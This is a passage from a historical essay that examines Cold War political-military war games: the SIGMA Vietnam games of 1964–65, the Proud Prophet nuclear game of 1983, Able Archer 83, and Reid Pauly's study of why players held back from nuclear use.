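| Bombing brings China into the war (II-65, in Schneider's summary) | Unclear | Wrong; China sent support troops but did not fight a ground war |

Much of the dates' accuracy probably came from the designers and from luck. The results that came from play are less precise, but they are the valuable ones. In both games, which had different Blue players, Red kept fighting, as North Vietnam did in the actual war.

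The two games were not independent tests of the answer they shared, because the same agency designed both and gave Control the same freedom to rule by judgment. Schneider, who admires the games, told the panel that Control mostly guessed in the right direction about public opinion and the Viet Cong's will to fight. She thought another twenty or a hundred runs might have led to very different outcomes.

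### What Red already believed

Schneider has suggested a link between Red's play and research at RAND. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in Southeast Asia, told the panel that the research began when RAND staff visited William Sullivan, who led the government's task force on Vietnam. He gave them a list of questions, including one from McNamara about what made the Viet Cong tick. RAND's researchers carried out about 145 interviews, mostly with prisoners and defectors. They found a disciplined enemy that believed it was fighting for national independence and social justice. When they briefed John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense who handled Vietnam for McNamara, he said that if they were right, the United States was fighting on the wrong side.

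Schneider told the panel that Sullivan had played on Red in I-64. She thought McNaughton had played on Red in both 1964 games, but was not sure. McNaughton, an assistant secretary, would have been out of place among the colonels of I-64, but he may have sat with the senior policy team that also met during that game. If people who had commissioned or heard the research then played the Viet Cong and advised Control, the game partly repeated what they already thought.

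The timing weakens this argument in the case of SIGMA I-64. Sullivan's task force dates from February 1964, so RAND could hardly have finished 145 interviews by early April. Elliott places McNaughton's briefing after the August Tonkin Gulf resolution, in which Congress authorized Johnson to use force. The findings might have reached some players before the September game, but even Schneider says the study came out late.

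Robert Johnson's committee is a better candidate. It had reported a month before I-64, the CIA took part in both the committee and the game, and Ford writes that he had direct contact with both. Intelligence officers who expected Hanoi to answer escalation with escalation sat on every team in April, and Hanoi did in the game. They turned out to be right. But a game in which experts act out their existing judgment adds little evidence for that judgment. It may still be useful by making people who disagree, such as Blue's believers in airpower, work through the consequences of their own plan.

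### Nuclear weapons and China

Officials were thinking about nuclear weapons in Vietnam while the games went on. A State Department scenario of 23 May 1964 suggested that the government consider using them if China entered the war in force.

According to secondary accounts of II-64, Blue was asked to consider using nuclear weapons, and a commander who requested authority to use them was refused. Blue also reportedly split over whether to strike China's nuclear sites. China had no bomb yet, and the Nautilus Institute dates its first nuclear explosion to 16 October 1964, the month after the game. According to the same accounts, Control ruled during play that there would be no nuclear use and no Chinese entry into the war. These details need some caution because Ford's summary of the game mentions none of them.

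If the accounts are right, the absence of nuclear use in II-64 is not evidence of restraint, because the players were not allowed to use nuclear weapons. The commander's refused request for them is more informative, but how informative depends on who refused it. If Blue's own leaders did, they made a choice under pressure, much as the Berlin players had. If Control did, the refusal was a rule of the game, and only the commander's wish to have the weapons came from a player.

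Control's decision to rule out a Chinese attack matters just as much, because the State Department's planners had tied nuclear use to such an attack. Without it, Blue lost its most likely reason for wanting the weapons. The ruling also made heavy bombing safer for Blue than it would have been for Johnson. Blue still reached a stalemate, which slightly strengthens the finding that bombing would not work. But the game could not show whether bombing would bring China in, or what American leaders would do if Chinese armies were defeating their troops.

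Myers addressed this gap in his critique, writing that if bombing would fail and the United States was reluctant to use nuclear weapons, there was "a grave question" about how it was supposed to win. The same question came up outside the game in November 1964, when William Bundy led a group drawing up options for attacking the North. He quietly asked two members to find out whether their superiors thought an extreme communist reaction might force a choice between defeat on the ground and tactical nuclear weapons. Bundy expected nuclear use to have "catastrophic" consequences, and the group did not pursue the matter.

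### Gradual pressure or a heavy blow

The Joint Chiefs had never much liked gradual pressure and wanted to hit the North hard from the start. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover Institution panel that the choice between these approaches was the central argument of 1964, and that the SIGMA games mostly examined the gradual one. He thought the games would have been far more useful if they had also included intensive bombing and an invasion of the North. He pointed to 1972, when the United States bombed without most of its earlier limits and Hanoi agreed to a peace.

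Moyar is right about the design. At the end of I-64, Blue had two choices left, and one was his option, a much larger war against the North. The players judged that it might bring in China, but the game ended before anyone played it. When small-scale bombing fails in a game, the result is compatible with both LeMay's view that there was too little of it and Ford's view that the target was wrong.

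Most of the good replies to Moyar come from outside the games. If the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South, as Ford and his colleague argued, no amount of damage to the North would have been enough. A panel of intelligence officers in William Bundy's group pointed out that most North Vietnamese lived in villages that largely supported themselves, so bombing could wreck the country's industry without having a "crucial effect" on most people's daily lives. Elliott added that bombing had failed to break German morale in the Second World War and had strengthened the will to fight in North Vietnam.

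Moyar can answer the point about the South, because by early 1965 Hanoi was sending entire divisions there, and those divisions depended on the North. His example of 1972 is less convincing, because by then the United States had improved relations with China and was withdrawing its troops. A heavy attack in 1965 would have hit a government with stronger allies and less reason to settle. The agreement of January 1973 also let North Vietnamese forces stay in the South, so it achieved much less than Rostow had hoped to get from bombing.

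Moyar may therefore be right about the games even if he is wrong about the war. The games provide evidence against the policy Johnson adopted, but very little about the one the Joint Chiefs preferred.

### Who listened

Schneider and Ganz name McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, as two senior officials whose confidence in bombing fell because of the games. Ball clearly used I-64. A few weeks after it, he asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks when a recent war game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic." According to the CIA history, there is no sign of an answer. But Ball had helped to study the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany and was probably already skeptical. In October he wrote a 67-page attack on the government's Vietnam policy, relying on Robert Johnson's committee for the likely results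 of bombing. The paper included a political settlement as one of four options, and Ball sent it to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on it.

The case that the games changed McCone's mind is weaker. On 18 May 1964, six weeks after I-64, he joined McNamara and William Bundy in warning Johnson that South Vietnam might be lost without action against the North. A week later he wrote that air attacks would be more decisive than troops and possibly conclusive. After II-64 he still wanted bombing, but larger and more sudden than the government planned. In April 1965 he opposed a growing ground war combined with bombing too light to hurt Hanoi. Ford's evidence makes him look more like an ally of LeMay than someone who had accepted the lesson of the games.

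A better example of the games' influence may be a State Department official named Green, who Schneider thinks played in 1964. In February 1965 Green advised William Bundy that fear of further bombing was unlikely to make Hanoi give in.

Several powerful players rejected the results. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and McGeorge Bundy found their conclusions "too harsh." Schneider and Ganz report that McNamara thought the games put too much emphasis on human emotion and too little on rational calculation of damage. LeMay and McNamara disagreed about most things in 1964, but Control's freedom in making rulings gave both of them grounds to dismiss the same result.

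The intelligence agencies did not apply the lesson either. On 9 October 1964, a few weeks after II-64, they issued a formal estimate that Hanoi would probably respond to gradually increasing air attacks by suspending its own attacks in the South for a time and resuming them later. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which turned out to be right, was the only agency to dissent.

### Why accurate games changed so little

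Timing largely explains why SIGMA II-65 had little influence on Johnson's decision to send more troops. Moyar puts Johnson's decisive meetings on 21 and 22 July 1965, before the game began on 26 July, and Johnson announced the commitment on 28 July, during play. Schneider dated the game from 26 July to 5 August, but the catalog entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* lists three moves between 26 and 30 July. The later end date may include the review by senior officials. The agency had planned a briefing of a few hours for senior officials, but they cut it to thirty minutes, and the game's director spent three paragraphs of his report complaining about the cut.

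The 1964 games came early enough to influence policy, but Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president. Johnson made many of his decisions over Tuesday lunches with a few advisers, of whom McNamara was the most influential. The games belonged to the Joint Chiefs, whom McNamara worked to keep divided and away from decisions on Vietnam. Schneider considers this rivalry the main reason the games had so little effect.

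The Joint Chiefs were best placed to publicize the game, but they disagreed with its findings and had no wish to press them on him anyway. On 2 June 1964, less than two months after their own agency's game, they recommended military action to destroy North Vietnam's will and ability to support the war.

A more cynical explanation is that the games kept the Joint Chiefs busy without anyone having to act on the results. It rests on a remark by William Bundy, quoted in McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty*. Bundy later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for officials who might otherwise have pushed Johnson into steps he did not want to take. Johnson faced an election in November and hoped to keep Vietnam out of the news until then. However, Bundy was talking about all of the planning that spring, and his remark does not show that anyone ordered a war game for that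 purpose. The explanation also fits II-64 poorly, because McGeorge Bundy and Wheeler spent their own time on that game. The games may well have had this effect, whatever their sponsors intended.

The game format was probably not the main obstacle, since ordinary memoranda with the same message also had little effect. Rusk may never have learned that Robert Johnson's committee had rejected Rostow's idea. In November 1964 the intelligence officers in William Bundy's group concluded that bombing would probably fail, but Bundy's final report to senior officials left out their dissent. In Ford's view, policymakers trusted their own estimates of the situation more. Unlike analysts, they also had to act, and they worried more about America's position in the world than about Vietnam itself.

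The games also left out the hardest decision, whether Blue should be in Vietnam at all. Schneider notes that most of them took for granted the "domino theory," that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbors would follow. The CIA's Board of National Estimates doubted this in June 1964, and a game could have explored the question, but the theory was used as Blue's reason for being there. When bombing fails, players who accept that premise will look for a better way to fight and have little reason to consider leaving.

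Johnson reasoned the same way without help from the games. On 30 December 1964 he cabled his ambassador in Saigon, "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air," and said he was ready to send substantially more Americans to fight on the ground. Moyar believes that Johnson expected a long and bloody war that would lose him support, but that he thought the consequences of leaving would be worse. If so, even a perfect briefing on the SIGMA games would have added little to what he already believed.

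## Proud Prophet, 1983

The findings of the SIGMA games may never have gone further than Robert McNamara, but in 1983 a later secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, secretly played in a war game himself. The game, Proud Prophet, simulated a war in Europe between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist governments of Eastern Europe. It ended with an order for a general nuclear attack. People often cite it as evidence that a nuclear war cannot stay limited. Some also credit it with turning the Reagan administration away from plans to fight one.

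The public record is too thin to support all of this. Government censors blacked out the official account of the play, so the story of the simulated nuclear war comes from two men who were there and a journalist, who all published it about thirty or more years later.

### What the official report contains

The National Defense University, the Pentagon's college for senior officers and officials, wrote an after-action report on the game in 1984. The Defense Department released a censored version on 20 December 2012. According to the report, the game involved more than 200 people and twelve days of play spread over seven weeks, and its war was set in 1986. Computer models determined the results of ground combat and the movement of supplies, and experts judged much of the rest. Participants came from the armed services and their reserves, the CIA, the State Department and the Coast Guard.

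The designers wanted players to make decisions while a threat was growing but still ambiguous, to learn how a war might start, and to fight a global one. They also wanted to explore the risks and benefits of escalating with conventional forces and to look for opportunities to end the war. Their listed objectives did not include finding out whether leaders would use nuclear weapons. The outbreak of war in Proud Prophet is not a finding, because the objectives required a global war and a Blue team that settled the crisis by diplomacy would have spoiled the exercise.

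The report warns that the events of the game were only a few of many possible responses, and calls its findings tentative. The same caution applies to any game played only once, but many who have since cited Proud Prophet have ignored it.

The censors blacked out the whole chapter on the course of play. They left in the Red team's strategic plan, which is useful for judging how Red behaved. But readers can't learn from the released text who fired the first nuclear weapon, what it was aimed at, or how the war ended.

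### Who tells the rest of the story

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, watched both sides as the game's official chronicler and wrote about it in his book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Phillip Karber directed the small center at National Defense University that created the game, and he described it to the Polish scholar Albert Świdziński in a 2022 interview. William Langewiesche published a detailed narrative in the New York Times in December 2024. Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official, drew on all three accounts for "Chinese Nuclear Strategy" (2026), an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal.

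There are probably fewer independent witnesses than it seems. Langewiesche did not take part in the game, and the released report could not have been his source for details such as the number of shells fired. Karber is the most likely source for them. If so, the step-by-step story depends mainly on one man's memory after about forty years, and he helped create the game.

Karber and Bracken are also the sources for Weinberger's secret role. By their account, Thomas Schelling met Weinberger and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in November 1981. Schelling proposed that both men take part in a game that would test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. Weinberger agreed, but he feared that players would behave differently if they knew he was watching, and that a leak would alarm the Soviet Union at a tense time. So Karber stood in for him, and Ray Sitton,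 a retired Air Force general, stood in for John Vessey, who had replaced Jones as chairman. Schelling directed Control. Every morning Karber went over the situation with Weinberger and Vessey, either at the Pentagon or by secure telephone.

General Wheeler had played in SIGMA II-64 as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so retellings are wrong about the chairman when they sometimes describe Proud Prophet as the first war game in which a secretary of defense and a chairman took part. It is less clear how much Secretary Weinberger took part himself. According to War Room, play ran around the clock, so some of Blue's decisions probably came up between Karber's morning visits. Only the handful of people who knew about the arrangement could have said which orders were Weinberger's own and which were Karber's best guess at what he would want.

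### From Bonn to a general nuclear attack

The first full day of play was 2 May 1983, and the fighting phase began on 13 June. In Langewiesche's account, Soviet forces mobilized under cover of a huge training exercise and secretly released a biological agent in Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to work out who had done it, then moved its forces into defensive positions along the West German border.

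When the Warsaw Pact attacked, NATO held in the south and center but fell back in the north. Red also used chemical weapons on Ramstein and other air bases, so NATO could fly fewer missions against Soviet tanks. On the fifth day of the simulated war, with Soviet troops near Hamburg and the northern line close to collapse, Weinberger authorized nuclear artillery. Langewiesche puts the number at 11 shells, each with an explosive power below one kiloton, less than a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

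The Soviet advance stopped. Red answered with its own nuclear artillery, in what War Room describes as an attempt to halt reinforcements from NATO's rear. For about two days both sides kept their nuclear fire close to the front line, and it seemed they might continue to do so.

Then the exchanges spread north and south along the front. Both sides began using aircraft and missiles to strike targets far behind it with warheads of tens of kilotons. After three days of nuclear fighting, they had destroyed Bonn, Hamburg, every NATO and Warsaw Pact air base in the region, and dozens of bridges over the Oder, the river between East Germany and Poland. Throughout, each command used a text "hotline" to explain to the other that its strikes were limited, but neither trusted the other's messages.

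By the fifth day of nuclear fighting, both sides were using high-yield strategic warheads in West Germany, the Low Countries, Poland and Kaliningrad, a Soviet territory on the Baltic. By the seventh, dozens more had hit France, England and eastern Poland. The players aimed them all at military targets, but the explosions destroyed Paris, London, Amsterdam, Rotterdam, Brussels and every major city in Germany and Poland. Other strikes hit Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Alaska and Hawaii. According to Frank Jones, Weinberger then ordered the general nuclear response, the last stage of NATO's strategy.

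The figure of half a billion dead comes from Bracken, who adds that at least as many again would have died later from radiation and starvation. It is hard to reconcile with the events of the game. Jones writes that the continental United States and the European part of the Soviet Union were still untouched before the last order. He can't be quite right about the Soviet Union, because Langewiesche lists strikes on Belarus and the Baltic republics, which were part of it. But if most of both superpowers had escaped until then, the half billion probably includes the people whom the final attack would have killed. By these accounts Weinberger gave the order on about the eleventh or twelfth of the game's twelve days, so the players can have had little time to act out the consequences. The number is then somebody's estimate of what the order would have done, and Jones, who repeats it, does not explain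 who made it or how.

### Where NATO's doctrine supplied the next step

Blue followed MC 14/3, a 1967 NATO document that sets out the strategy of flexible response. In the first stage, direct defense, NATO tries to defeat an attack at the level of violence the attacker has chosen. In the second, deliberate escalation, NATO raises the violence in steps, with nuclear weapons if necessary, to convince the attacker that the losses from continuing will outweigh the gains. The last stage is the general nuclear response, which the document, as quoted in War Room, calls "the ultimate deterrent and, if used, the ultimate military response." It is a massive attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, "as required," cities and industry.

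MC 14/3 specifies what kind of step a commander takes next, but not when to take it or how large to make it. Blue also used a modified but realistic version of the secret American plan for nuclear war. Whoever acted as president went through real checklists and picked from options the military had prepared.

| Step | What the design or the doctrine supplied | What somebody had to decide |
|---|---|---|
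| Biological attack on Bonn | An objective that called for an ambiguous threat, so perhaps the whole event | Perhaps Red's timing and target |
| Collapse of NATO's northern line | A computer model's ruling on ground combat | How both sides placed their forces |
| Blue's 11 artillery shells | Deliberate escalation as the next stage | To use nuclear weapons at all, when, and how many |
| Red's artillery in reply | Soviet war plans as American experts understood them | To match Blue's attack without going far beyond it |
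| Strikes on air bases, bridges and ports | Plans that both sides already had | To stop confining nuclear fire to the front |
| High-yield strikes across Europe | Prepared options in the American plan | To pick those options |
| General nuclear response | The last stage of MC 14/3 | To order it and not seek a ceasefire |

The most interesting decision in the game was to fire the 11 shells. The officials who played the Berlin games of 1961 also faced a military crisis, but they almost never came near using nuclear weapons. Weinberger, if the order was his, faced a much worse crisis. In the computer model, his line was breaking. The enemy had already used biological and chemical weapons, and under NATO's strategy nuclear artillery was the proper next step. He could still have accepted the loss of northern Germany or asked for terms.

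He might not have fired the shells in a real war. Schelling had proposed the game as a test of existing plans, and a player who wants to know where a plan leads has good reason to carry it out even where he would otherwise hesitate. Frank Jones, who takes the game very seriously, thinks it shows decision makers following doctrine without questioning it. If he is right, the game is better evidence about the doctrine than about the men who followed it.

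Proud Prophet makes better sense as a test of a plan. NATO assumed that a limited nuclear strike would persuade Soviet leaders to stop and accept a ceasefire. Red did not stop for long, and Blue's only remaining option under the strategy was a larger strike. Paul Nitze rejected Schelling's idea of a nuclear signal for much the same reason. The game showed one way the plan could fail, but that counts against the plan only if a Soviet government might really have behaved as Red did.

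### The two days near the front

Short accounts of the game usually skip from the first nuclear shells to the end of Europe. The blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* quotes an extreme version, credited to Bracken, in which "every simulated scenario" ended in total nuclear war, with or without China or Britain, and the lesson was that "there is no such thing as de-escalation." The after-action report describes one game, not a series of scenarios. Langewiesche's narrative also includes a period when both sides had used nuclear weapons, but only on the battlefield.

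In his 1961 paper on Berlin, Schelling predicted that after a first nuclear strike, the fighting would either pause or grow into general war. In Proud Prophet, it paused for about two days and then grew into general war. Karber says that the Soviet side answered limited strikes with massive retaliation. That may be a fair description of the whole week, but not of the Soviet side's first response, which was to answer artillery with artillery.

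The lull shows that the first use of nuclear weapons in this game did not lead automatically to general war. The players reached that point only after about a week and a long series of further decisions. The 11 shells did halt the Soviet advance, as a supporter of limited nuclear options could point out, but this is a weak defense of those options because Blue gained only a couple of days, and Hamburg, the city nearest the breakthrough, was gone by the end of the third day.

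Knowing why the lull ended would help a great deal, because one of the game's stated objectives was to find opportunities to end the war, and these two days look like the best one. None of the accounts reports whether either side offered terms or which side first hit targets in the rear, though that information is presumably in the chapter that the censors blacked out. If Blue was first, it may have been following a list in its own plans. If Red was first, the escalation depended on what a group of Americans believed about Soviet strategy.

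The way the teams communicated may also have affected the outcome. The accounts of Proud Prophet mention only a text hotline between the two commands, and Averch and Lavin had seen such limited communication push players in RAND's games toward military moves. Real governments could also have used ambassadors, neutral countries and private contacts. Those might not have led to a better outcome, but leaving them out of a game makes distrust more likely.

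### A Soviet Union played by Americans

Red's players came from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere in the American government. They used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, and the report's chapter on Red's strategy describes that understanding. Red's first goal was to preserve the Communist Party's power, and its second was to defend the homeland. It also aimed to expand its control at every opportunity. In Red's theory of war, the result depends heavily on the forces each side has at the start, which gives a commander a reason to strike early and hard.

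The plan also had 14 strategic principles. Under one, Red was to treat truces and peace talks as time to regroup and deceive the enemy. Under another, it was advised to use "reflexive control," a technique for leading an opponent to do what you want without realizing it. A team with these instructions was unlikely to take a lull as the beginning of a settlement, or to believe a hotline message about limited aims. But other principles favored restraint. Red was to be patient, avoid asking for everything at once, and accept compromises as a basis for new demands. It was also supposed to use Western cultural concerns to discourage the West from using nuclear weapons. Red could have stopped after the first exchange, kept what it had taken, and still followed its plan.

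Frank Jones concludes from Red's behavior that the American participants had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But no Soviet officer took part, so the game shows only that the Americans on Red read Soviet doctrine differently from the Americans who had written NATO's plans, and either group might have been right.

American intelligence gave Red's reading some support. The National Security Archive (2016), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, published a secret estimate written about four years after the game. In it, the intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders had "strong incentives" to strike first if they had convincing evidence that an American nuclear attack was coming, but would have to weigh the probable devastation of their own country. This too was an American judgment, and the same agencies had trained some of Red's players, so the agreement is not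 very surprising.

The American Red teams in the Berlin games had been cautious, but in 1983 Red opened with germ warfare. The difference may come from the designers' need for a big war, or from twenty years of Soviet arms building and the darker view many American officials took of it. Either way, a reader who treats both the Berlin games and the 1983 game as evidence about the Soviet Union has to explain why Red behaved so differently in them.

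Having Americans play both sides is less of a problem for the game's lesson about signals. According to Jones, the after-action report observes that signals one side thinks are simple and clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game." The two teams shared a language, a government and often a career, so Soviet and American leaders would probably have found it even harder to understand each other's nuclear strikes. This is about as close as any of these games came to testing Schelling's idea of using a few nuclear explosions as a message.

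The sentence does not appear in the searchable text of the declassified report that Jones's article links to. The scan may have garbled the page, or Jones may have taken the sentence from another release or from someone's description of the report. Until somebody finds the page, it is safer to credit the observation to Jones. The breakdown on the hotline also has another possible explanation. Red's plan was to expect and practice deception, so its players may have understood Blue's messages and decided not to believe them.

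### Able Archer 83 and its written nuclear strikes

Five months after Proud Prophet, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which it also used nuclear weapons against an advancing enemy and the enemy also kept coming. Despite these similarities, NATO's own summary of the exercise, in Nate Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013), shows that it was not a second game with the same result.

Able Archer, an annual exercise for headquarters staff with no troops in the field, ran from 7 to 11 November 1983. Its purpose was to practice the procedures for moving from conventional war to chemical and nuclear war, so the designers wrote most of the war in advance. In the events scripted before play began, a new leadership took over in "Orange," a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, which then invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Orange attacked NATO on 4 November and used chemical weapons on 6 November.

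On the first day, NATO's supreme commander in Europe asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons. On the second, he requested permission for a limited strike on fixed targets in Eastern Europe, which NATO carried out on the morning of the third. According to the summary, "Blue's use of nuclear weapons did not stop Orange's aggression." The commander asked for more strikes late on 9 November, got approval the next afternoon, and launched them on the morning of 11 November. The exercise then ended on its long-planned schedule.

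The requests and approvals were not evidence of anyone's willingness to use nuclear weapons, because the staff could not practice a nuclear release unless somebody asked for one and somebody else agreed. They also could not practice the follow-on procedure unless the first strike failed, so Orange had to keep advancing, whereas Red could have chosen to stop in Proud Prophet. A deputy played the supreme commander, Washington and London took part through small staff cells, and the exercise's directors played NATO's political side.

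The National Security Archive describes the exercise more dramatically, calling the second round of strikes "essentially a carte blanche escalation" and saying that a full-scale nuclear war had broken out, with almost nothing left to destroy. NATO's summary supports only the claim that NATO carried out further strikes. According to an American after-action report that Nate Jones published, NATO's commander had decided beforehand to reduce the level of nuclear exchange. There was also less nuclear play than in earlier years, according to NATO's summary.

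Able Archer is famous mainly for the Soviet reaction, which was real. In 1990 a board that advised the US president on intelligence found that the Warsaw Pact had flown more than 36 intelligence missions against the exercise, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them, and grounded nearly all other flights for a week. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. But when NATO's historian interviewed several senior participants in 2006, none recalled a scare. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet General Staff, did not remember Able Archer by name and said he had felt no immediate threat of war, though he considered the larger NATO exercises around it the most dangerous.

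If the board was right, the scripted exercise provides better evidence about misread signals than Proud Prophet does, because in November 1983 real Soviet commanders misread NATO's intentions while reacting to real NATO actions.

### Did the game change American strategy?

Bracken reports that the game had a large effect. In the early 1980s, American strategists were proposing many ways to fight the Soviet Union, including demonstration nuclear strikes, attacks on Soviet leaders, attacks on Soviet bases in the Far East, and launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. In Bracken's account, Weinberger and Vessey judged many of these ideas irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, and immediately rejected them. They dropped launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons. In later versions of the story, the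 whole idea of controlling escalation also fell out of favor, and the government turned to conventional forces, rapid reinforcement of Europe and missile defense.

Several of these changes began before Proud Prophet's first day of play in May 1983. Reagan said in a radio address on 17 April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." He announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against missiles, on 23 March 1983. Also that March, a large NATO exercise called Wintex-Cimex 83 practiced the full American reinforcement of Europe.

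Later events don't show a clear break either. In November, Able Archer rehearsed an early and limited nuclear strike. An American telegram had already described a shift toward a "low spectrum" version of the exercise in December 1982, six months before the game's fighting phase, so the exercise's reduced nuclear play is weak evidence of Proud Prophet's influence. NATO kept MC 14/3 as its strategy until 1991. Early in 1984, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Full-Bodied Triad* reported that more submarine-launched nuclear missiles were entering service and that a stealth bomber, a small intercontinental missile and a new cruise missile were on the way. It quoted the judgment that the modernization program was "right where we want it."

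This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. A government can build long-range missiles to deter an attack and still decide never to fire nuclear artillery on the fifth day of a war. NATO's strategy was also set by 16 governments, so an American secretary of defense could change his mind without being able to change the strategy. Weinberger may well have come out of the game much less willing to approve early nuclear use. Bracken was in a position to know, and the dated record neither contradicts nor confirms him on this narrower point. A revised war plan or a memorandum from Weinberger in the summer of 1983 would confirm it, but the released version of the after-action report omits the findings and their implications for policy.

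It is hard to see how the game itself could have tested launch on warning. By Frank Jones's account, the continental United States was still untouched when Weinberger gave the final order, and the published narratives describe no moment when Blue had to decide whether to fire its missiles before Soviet ones arrived. Weinberger may have rejected the idea during the months when he was thinking about nuclear war.

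Elsewhere Bracken describes a more modest lesson, saying Weinberger mainly learned that the government was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis" because it did not understand how one would develop. Other records support this, but they also show that the idea was not new. Schelling had told Weinberger much the same thing when he agreed to help design the game. After Wintex-Cimex 83, officials representing Weinberger complained that too few senior people in Washington had taken part. Their briefing slides warned of a "possible lack of adequate control on nuclear procedures," and NATO's equipment had rejected 251 of the 522 teletype messages the Pentagon sent to NATO headquarters. Playing through a crisis may have made Weinberger feel the problem more strongly than briefing slides could.

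The cause of Reagan's own change of mind is better documented. When officials told him about the Soviet response to Able Archer, he called the events "really scary." He wrote in his memoir that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike. He said he learned this from three years of dealing with the Russians and from talking with other heads of state who knew them.

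## Why players held back: the declassified games read together

Proud Prophet's nuclear war was unusual. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the declassified records of 26 political-military games that American officials played between 1958 and 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. Those who explained their restraint mostly said they feared retaliation, thought conventional weapons would work better, or worried about their reputations. They almost never said that using nuclear weapons would be wrong.

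The low count is fairly good evidence that officials of the time were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in a game. It is much harder to tell from the records why they were reluctant.

### What counts as holding back

Pauly began with the games that Lincoln Bloomfield and Thomas Schelling ran at MIT, then turned to presidential libraries and other archives. He looked at more than 26 games and kept the ones he considered strong tests of theories about why no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The players were what he calls "strategic elites," people who might plausibly advise a president on nuclear use. They faced opponents both with and without nuclear weapons.

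In a 2023 podcast from the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, Pauly said he had expected more nuclear use, if only because somebody would want to try it and see what happened. Schelling and Bloomfield had removed one temptation by not telling players when a game would end, because a team that knows the third round is the last can fire its nuclear weapons without facing the consequences. Designers interested in conventional war often ruled out nuclear weapons in advance, and Schelling and Bloomfield objected to this.

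Restraint means little if the scenario gives players no reason to consider nuclear weapons. Jan Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, complained that even Pauly's online appendix describes most scenarios in a few words. It calls POLEX I, the earliest game, a "Poland crisis." Blue fired no nuclear weapons in that game, which would be unsurprising if the crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, but striking if it was a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Until somebody sorts the games by how badly Blue was doing, we can't treat two in 26 as an estimate of how often officials would use nuclear weapons in a serious war.

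### Five explanations

The usual moral explanation for restraint is the nuclear taboo, a proposed moral or social prohibition on using nuclear weapons, distinct from fear of retaliation. Its supporters point to wars such as Vietnam, in which the United States used no nuclear weapons even though its enemy had none. Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist who made the idea well known, wrote of "taboo talk" among officials. Pauly borrowed her approach and searched the game records for talk that fitted each of five explanations, and Ludvik's review gives the results.

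| Explanation | What players should say if it is right | Games with such talk | Games where it was the only reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy will retaliate, or the war will escalate | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons would not help, or conventional ones would do | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | Others would think badly of us, or of me | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | It would be wrong | 3 (2 elsewhere in the review) | 0 |
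| Precedent | Other countries would find it easier to use them later | 1 | 0 |

Ludvik infers that deterrence alone, and to a limited degree practicality alone, may be enough to hold players back. Players gave only practical reasons in one game, SIGMA I-64, the April 1964 game on Vietnam. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared alongside another reason, so they may work only in combination. This is a sensible reading of the table, but it assumes that players stated all their reasons.

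The explanations also predict different behavior. If only deterrence matters, players should be willing to use nuclear weapons when they face little risk of retaliation. If only practicality matters, they should be willing when the weapons would work well. A taboo should hold them back in both cases.

One game, DETEX, came close to testing this. A participant said its designers had tried "to maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk" of small tactical weapons. The players acting as American policymakers still did not use them, because they could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. They may have been right, but players who found using nuclear weapons repugnant and wanted a respectable objection might have said the same thing. Pauly coded the passage as ambiguous.

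### Reading one transcript

A passage from EPSILON 72 shows how much depends on coding. Summing up for a team, a player reported that no member, military or civilian, had seen "any real role for nuclear weapons" in the limited fighting they faced. The player also reported "grave uncertainty" about whether political leaders would use them even in a larger war, and admitted, "We waltzed around this question." Nobody on the team would promise that the conflict would not escalate after a nuclear strike, or that the United States would achieve any worthwhile political goal if it did.

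Pauly coded the passage as deterrence because the team feared escalation. Ludvik would have added practicality, since the team began by saying that it did not need the weapons. The passage contains at least two more reasons for restraint. One is doubt about political leaders. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, notes that Pauly also found restraint where players thought the president opposed nuclear use. The other is doubt about political goals. Michaels argues that scholars who write about practicality usually ask whether a nuclear weapon suits the target but overlook whether using it would settle the dispute.

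Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, though not necessarily wrong. His preferred readings of EPSILON 72 and DETEX could raise the number of games coded for practicality from nine to as many as eleven, almost as many as for deterrence. The finding that players rarely talked about ethics is more secure, because neither passage contains a moral argument on any reading.

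### Does silence count against the taboo?

Ludvik thinks that if most policymakers had held a moral prohibition on nuclear use, some of them would have mentioned it. He sees a similar result in surveys of the public. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness.

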